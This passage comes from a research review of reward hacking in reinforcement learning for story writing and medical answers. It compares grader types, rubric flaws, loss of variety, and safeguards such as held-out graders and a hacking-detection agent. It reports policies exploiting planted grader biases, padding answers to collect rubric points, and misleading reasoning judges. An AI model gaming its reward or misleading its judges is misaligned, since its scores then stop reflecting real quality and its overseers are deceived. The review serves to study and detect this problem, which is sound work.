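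The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and calculated

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers.

If 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds of self-praise are 0.25 and 0.43, and the odds ratio is 0.58. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

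| Planted bias | Training prompts | Odds ratio | Step where hacking began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain words | General | 1.09 | 116 |
| Blessings | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Layout | General | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | General | 0.53 | 478 |

Hacking started late when the feature tended to occur in bad answers, presumably because training for quality suppressed the feature at first. Six runs are too few to say much more, and none of the ratios is far above 1. If the pattern holds for fiction, a policy should quickly learn to exploit a grader's excessive bias toward rich description, and a developer would have trouble noticing that bias, because rich description also occurs in good stories.

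After hacking began, the share of answers with the rewarded feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in every run except the one that rewarded a layout. Qwen3-4B had trouble producing that layout even when the prompt asked for it directly, succeeding 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus made hacking start sooner but hardly changed how fast the layout spread afterwards.

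Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It can read the prompts, outputs, total scores and rubrics, but not the two judges' separate scores. The agent compares early outputs with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, counts how often the suspected feature occurs and then narrows down the step where it began to rise sharply. The best version found the bias in all six runs, and its estimates were off from the reference step by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the layout run, where the habit spread gradually and had no clear starting point. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed half the cases. However, every run had a single planted bias, and a real grader of fiction is likely to have several.

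### When a rubric helps writing and harms medicine

Rubric training can improve writing even where it damages other skills. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B separately on writing, dialogue, science and medicine, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward in each case. The model trained on writing rose from 49.2 to 64.6 on WritingBench and from 27.9 to 35.0 on Creative Writing v3. Two judges given no rubric preferred its texts to the untrained model's in nearly every pair.

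The medical policy did much worse. Its score on case-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long, and in one of them the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters. The paper attributes the drop to the weighted sum, which lets a policy miss the one criterion that matters and make up the points on easy ones. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if a whole group was met, the score recovered to 34.9. Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped.

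The paper leaves open why writing did not get worse. Merely naming a checklist item earned about a third as much as adding real content in medicine, and nothing detectable in writing. That difference might help explain the result, but naming earned nothing in science either, and the science policy still got worse. No people compared the texts, so the judges of writing may favor the same kind of prose as the training judge. The rubric may also account for little of the improvement. Simply imitating a set of sample responses brought Qwen3-4B to 63.9 and 35.5 on the same two benchmarks, and the larger Qwen3-8B did better on Creative Writing v3 with imitation (43.8) than with the rubric reward (38.9).

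In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models recheck the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. The share that all three judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% in medicine with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

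A stronger grader did not fix the rubric's flaws. Judges using the rubric preferred the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded responses for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. A fiction rubric that listed only strengths would also fail to penalise faults. *POLARIS* should be less vulnerable to this problem because it can deduct more points for faults than it awards for strengths.

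### Story graders inside the training loop

Most of these experiments concern text other than fiction. The most direct test for fiction is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, in which Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained dozens of story-writing policies with different graders and tracked their scores from one fixed evaluator.

They first made a "gold" evaluator by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 21,000 LitBench pairs, each in both orders. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 other pairs and trained smaller graders, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the results. Half were answer-only graders and half were reasoning graders trained with GRPO.

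The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained with online DPO. Each step used two new stories for each of 192 prompts. Every ten steps, the gold evaluator compared the policy's latest stories with those of other policies and other stages of training, and Raychev and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings. A lead of D points means an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

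so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

The reasoning graders were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but training against the answer-only graders produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings.

| Policy size | Grader size | Lead with answer-only grader | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
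| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, or a win rate of about 67%. The intervals reflect only uncertainty in the comparisons, not variation between training runs, and each setting had one run per grader. Ratings also sometimes jumped by over 100 points between neighbouring snapshots, so a single peak is an unreliable measure. Averaging each run's five best snapshots gives the same seven-to-one result, with a lead of 107 points.

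Policies trained with reasoning graders also lost more of their progress, ending the roughly 460 steps an average of 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only graders. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, the policy's rating by its own grader rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Those gold ratings imply that the gold evaluator would prefer the stories from step 320 about 85% of the time. Larger policies seemed to peak sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, whereas the two smallest were still near their best at the end.

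Even among versions of the same grader, the more accurate one did not always train a better policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader every 50 steps and trained policies with the different versions. The step-250 version (79.2% accurate) trained a better policy than the step-300 version (82.3% accurate). This is a single comparison, so luck could explain it.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a grader because it counts every mistake equally, while the effect of training also depends on which kinds of stories the mistakes favor. Suppose grader A is wrong on a random 20% of pairs. Grader B is wrong on only 18%, but these are all the pairs where the worse story ends with a moral and the better one doesn't. Grader A still picks the better story in 80% of those pairs, so training against it teaches the policy to avoid the moral. Training against grader B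 teaches the policy to add one, even though B is more accurate overall. Raychev and colleagues make this argument in general form using the DPO loss, but they did not measure whether it explains their results.

Grader size had a more regular effect. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average rating of the five best snapshots rose from 1467 to 1513 to 1630 as the answer-only grader grew from 4 to 8 to 14 billion parameters, so making the grader larger than the policy still helped. Among reasoning graders, however, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

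### How far the gold ratings can be trusted

All these ratings come from the gold evaluator, which has its own biases. It gives answers without reasoning, belongs to the same model family as the graders, and was trained the same way as the answer-only graders. On stories unlike those in its training data, it may share the answer-only graders' biases, and policies trained against those graders would then get higher ratings without being better.

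Raychev and colleagues checked two settings with another judge, Qwen3-235B, which compared stories from the best snapshots of policies trained with each kind of grader. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 17 of 40 pairs when the graders had 4 billion parameters, and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The researchers call the total of 42 out of 80 inconclusive. But the gold ratings imply win rates of about 68% and 82% in these settings, or 60 of the 80 pairs. The second judge's result is well below that, with an interval from 42% to 63%, so the large leads in the table seem to depend on the gold evaluator's preferences. No human readers compared the stories, so it remains unclear which kind of grader is better.

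In the setting where both policy and grader had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak had the same opening line, which is another reason for doubt. A reader who opened a few of the stories would notice this at once, but a grader that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect it. If both stories start with the line, it doesn't affect the verdict, and the grader has no access to the hundreds of other stories that start the same way.

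### A study where reasoning judges seemed to win

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment on general instructions and got a seemingly opposite result. Their gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges on its scores, then used these judges to train three small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

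Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking, receiving nearly perfect scores from its own judge while its score from the gold judge fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, but did not prevent the hacking. Giving the judge a rubric written by the gold judge made it agree more with the gold judge on fixed answers, but the policy still learned to exploit it. With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising until the end of training, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had earned these scores by misleading the judges rather than by giving better answers.

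The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues' successful judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Reasoning judges trained with reinforcement learning alone also led to hacking. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning graders were trained this way too, and their gold evaluator had no reasoning to imitate. In both studies, models trained for long enough against reasoning graders that had learned only from correct verdicts ended up hacking them. The amount of reasoning also mattered. Judges that wrote about 40 tokens before a score led to worse hacking than those that wrote about 200, and neither worked as well as the full version, which wrote nearly 1,000.

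The studies differ more on graders that don't reason. These graders eventually failed in every run by Liu and colleagues but mostly held up in the runs by Raychev and colleagues. Liu and colleagues trained for more than twice as many steps, with a different algorithm and different tasks, and any of these could explain the different results.

### Stories that grow alike

Repeated opening lines are an extreme case of a wider loss of variety. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compares how versions of the same model from successive stages of post-training continue the same human-written stories. With each stage, the continuations varied less in theme, emotion and style.

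Training can make a model's stories less varied even when the grader is unbiased. If the best story a policy can write for a prompt scores 9.0 and a very different one scores 8.9, the policy with the highest average score always writes the first. A bias makes this worse because it favours the same feature, such as a setting in space, for every prompt, so stories on unrelated subjects all end up sharing it.

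Part of the apparent loss of variety depends on what researchers count. A base model's outputs vary widely, but many of them are bad. Suppose it writes ten different stories, of which three are readable, while a trained model writes ten readable stories with only five distinct plots. The base model has more variety overall, but the trained model offers five readable plots instead of three. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that post-training reduced variety in creative writing when quality was ignored, but that the result could reverse completely when quality was counted.

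Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, tried to keep variety by changing the training objective. For each story in the training data, they measured its deviation, meaning how much it differs from the other stories for the same prompt. They then gave pairs with an unusual winner more weight in DPO and in a related method, ORPO:

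weighted loss = deviation of the chosen story × ordinary loss.

Suppose a prompt about a lost key has ten preferred stories, nine about a locked door and one about a piano. With equal weights, the piano story provides 10% of the training signal. If the stories are weighted by deviation, and the piano story's deviation is three times that of each of the others, it provides 3/12, or 25%. A story still has to win its comparison first, so the method doesn't reward strangeness alone. Chung and colleagues trained on stories from r/WritingPrompts, using Llama 3.1 8B as one of two base models. VentureBeat reports that the results were more varied and still of high quality.

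*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) changes which pairs a model trains on instead of how they are weighted. From many responses to a prompt, it picks a good but unusual one as the winner and a poor but typical one as the loser. In one version, stories contained 35.1% more distinct words than the original Llama model's and had higher measured quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", an ordinary DPO model wrote 16 stories full of the words "witness", "global" and "perspective". A model trained with the new method avoided this repetition and got about the same average score from a reward model.

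### Safeguards and the evidence for them

A developer's first protection is a held-out grader, one that evaluates the policy but never provides its reward. Baldo and colleagues used one to discover that their stories were getting worse while the reward rose, and Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models in the same way for medical answers. But a held-out grader can't reveal a preference that it shares with the training grader, and Liu and colleagues' results show that a policy can earn high scores even from judges it never trained on. A held-out grader can therefore detect some problems but can't rule out others. It should at least come from another model family, and it must not also choose the training reward. Baldo and colleagues' creative-writing test is weaker here because the model that graded the stories had also proposed the penalties. In their parallel experiment on counselling,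 two other judges confirmed the benefit.

People who read the stories can catch problems that graders miss. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a model trained to propose scientific ideas reached almost the maximum reward without proposing any, and the researchers discovered this by reading its highest-scoring outputs. A small sample is usually enough to reveal a common habit. If a phrase occurs in 20% of stories, a person who reads 20 of them has a 93% chance of seeing it at least twice. If it occurs in 5%, the chance drops to 26%, so a small sample will miss many habits in their early stages. The stories should answer different prompts, because a phrase that recurs in stories written for one prompt may simply suit that prompt.

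Early stopping limits the damage once training starts to lower quality. Keeping the best snapshot from Baldo and colleagues' ordinary run, rather than the last, would have raised the score from 54.8 to 58.9. Evolving penalties raised the peak to 62.1, so stopping early would have preserved quality but missed gains that a better reward could provide. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training reward keeps rising throughout.

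Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other grader. The policy answers each question with the rubric in its prompt, and a program then calculates how probable the policy would find the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it.

The gap is usually negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write as if it had the rubric. With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, near the point where the panel's scores peaked. Its correlation with those scores was at least 0.91 in all four main runs. The test covered only medicine and science. It also requires a rubric, so a developer who trains only on readers' preferences couldn't use it.

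Two other common precautions have less support. One is a penalty that keeps the policy close to its original version. Liu and colleagues found that it did not stop reward hacking, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* it protected medical answers only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning. For stories, Raychev and colleagues got their highest gold ratings with the weakest penalty they tried. The other is to repair the grader. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to their counselling reward model's training data, chosen to correct the habits the policy had exploited. The reward model's accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new policy exploited it again, mostly through different habits.

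A diversity term in the reward should reduce repetition only if it distinguishes between drafts. If GRPO compares two stories and rewards each for how much it differs from the other, both get the same bonus, which cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found that increasing such a bonus made variety collapse faster. Its alternative, Team-GRPO, credits the set of answers as a whole. With groups of two, this produced 4.56 distinct answers on a test of open-ended generation, compared with 2.65 for ordinary GRPO, but quality fell from 9.04 to 8.51.

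The reward also depends on whether its terms are added or multiplied. If a dull but competent story gets 0.6 for quality and 0.3 for diversity, and nonsense gets 0.1 and 1.0, adding the terms favours the nonsense by 1.1 to 0.9. Multiplying them favours the competent story by 0.18 to 0.10. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that multiplies its reward terms in this way.

Training methods meant to preserve diversity can also miss the kind of variety readers care about. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* went beyond differences in wording and general meaning to examine how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall. Both became more uniform even in models trained with these methods.
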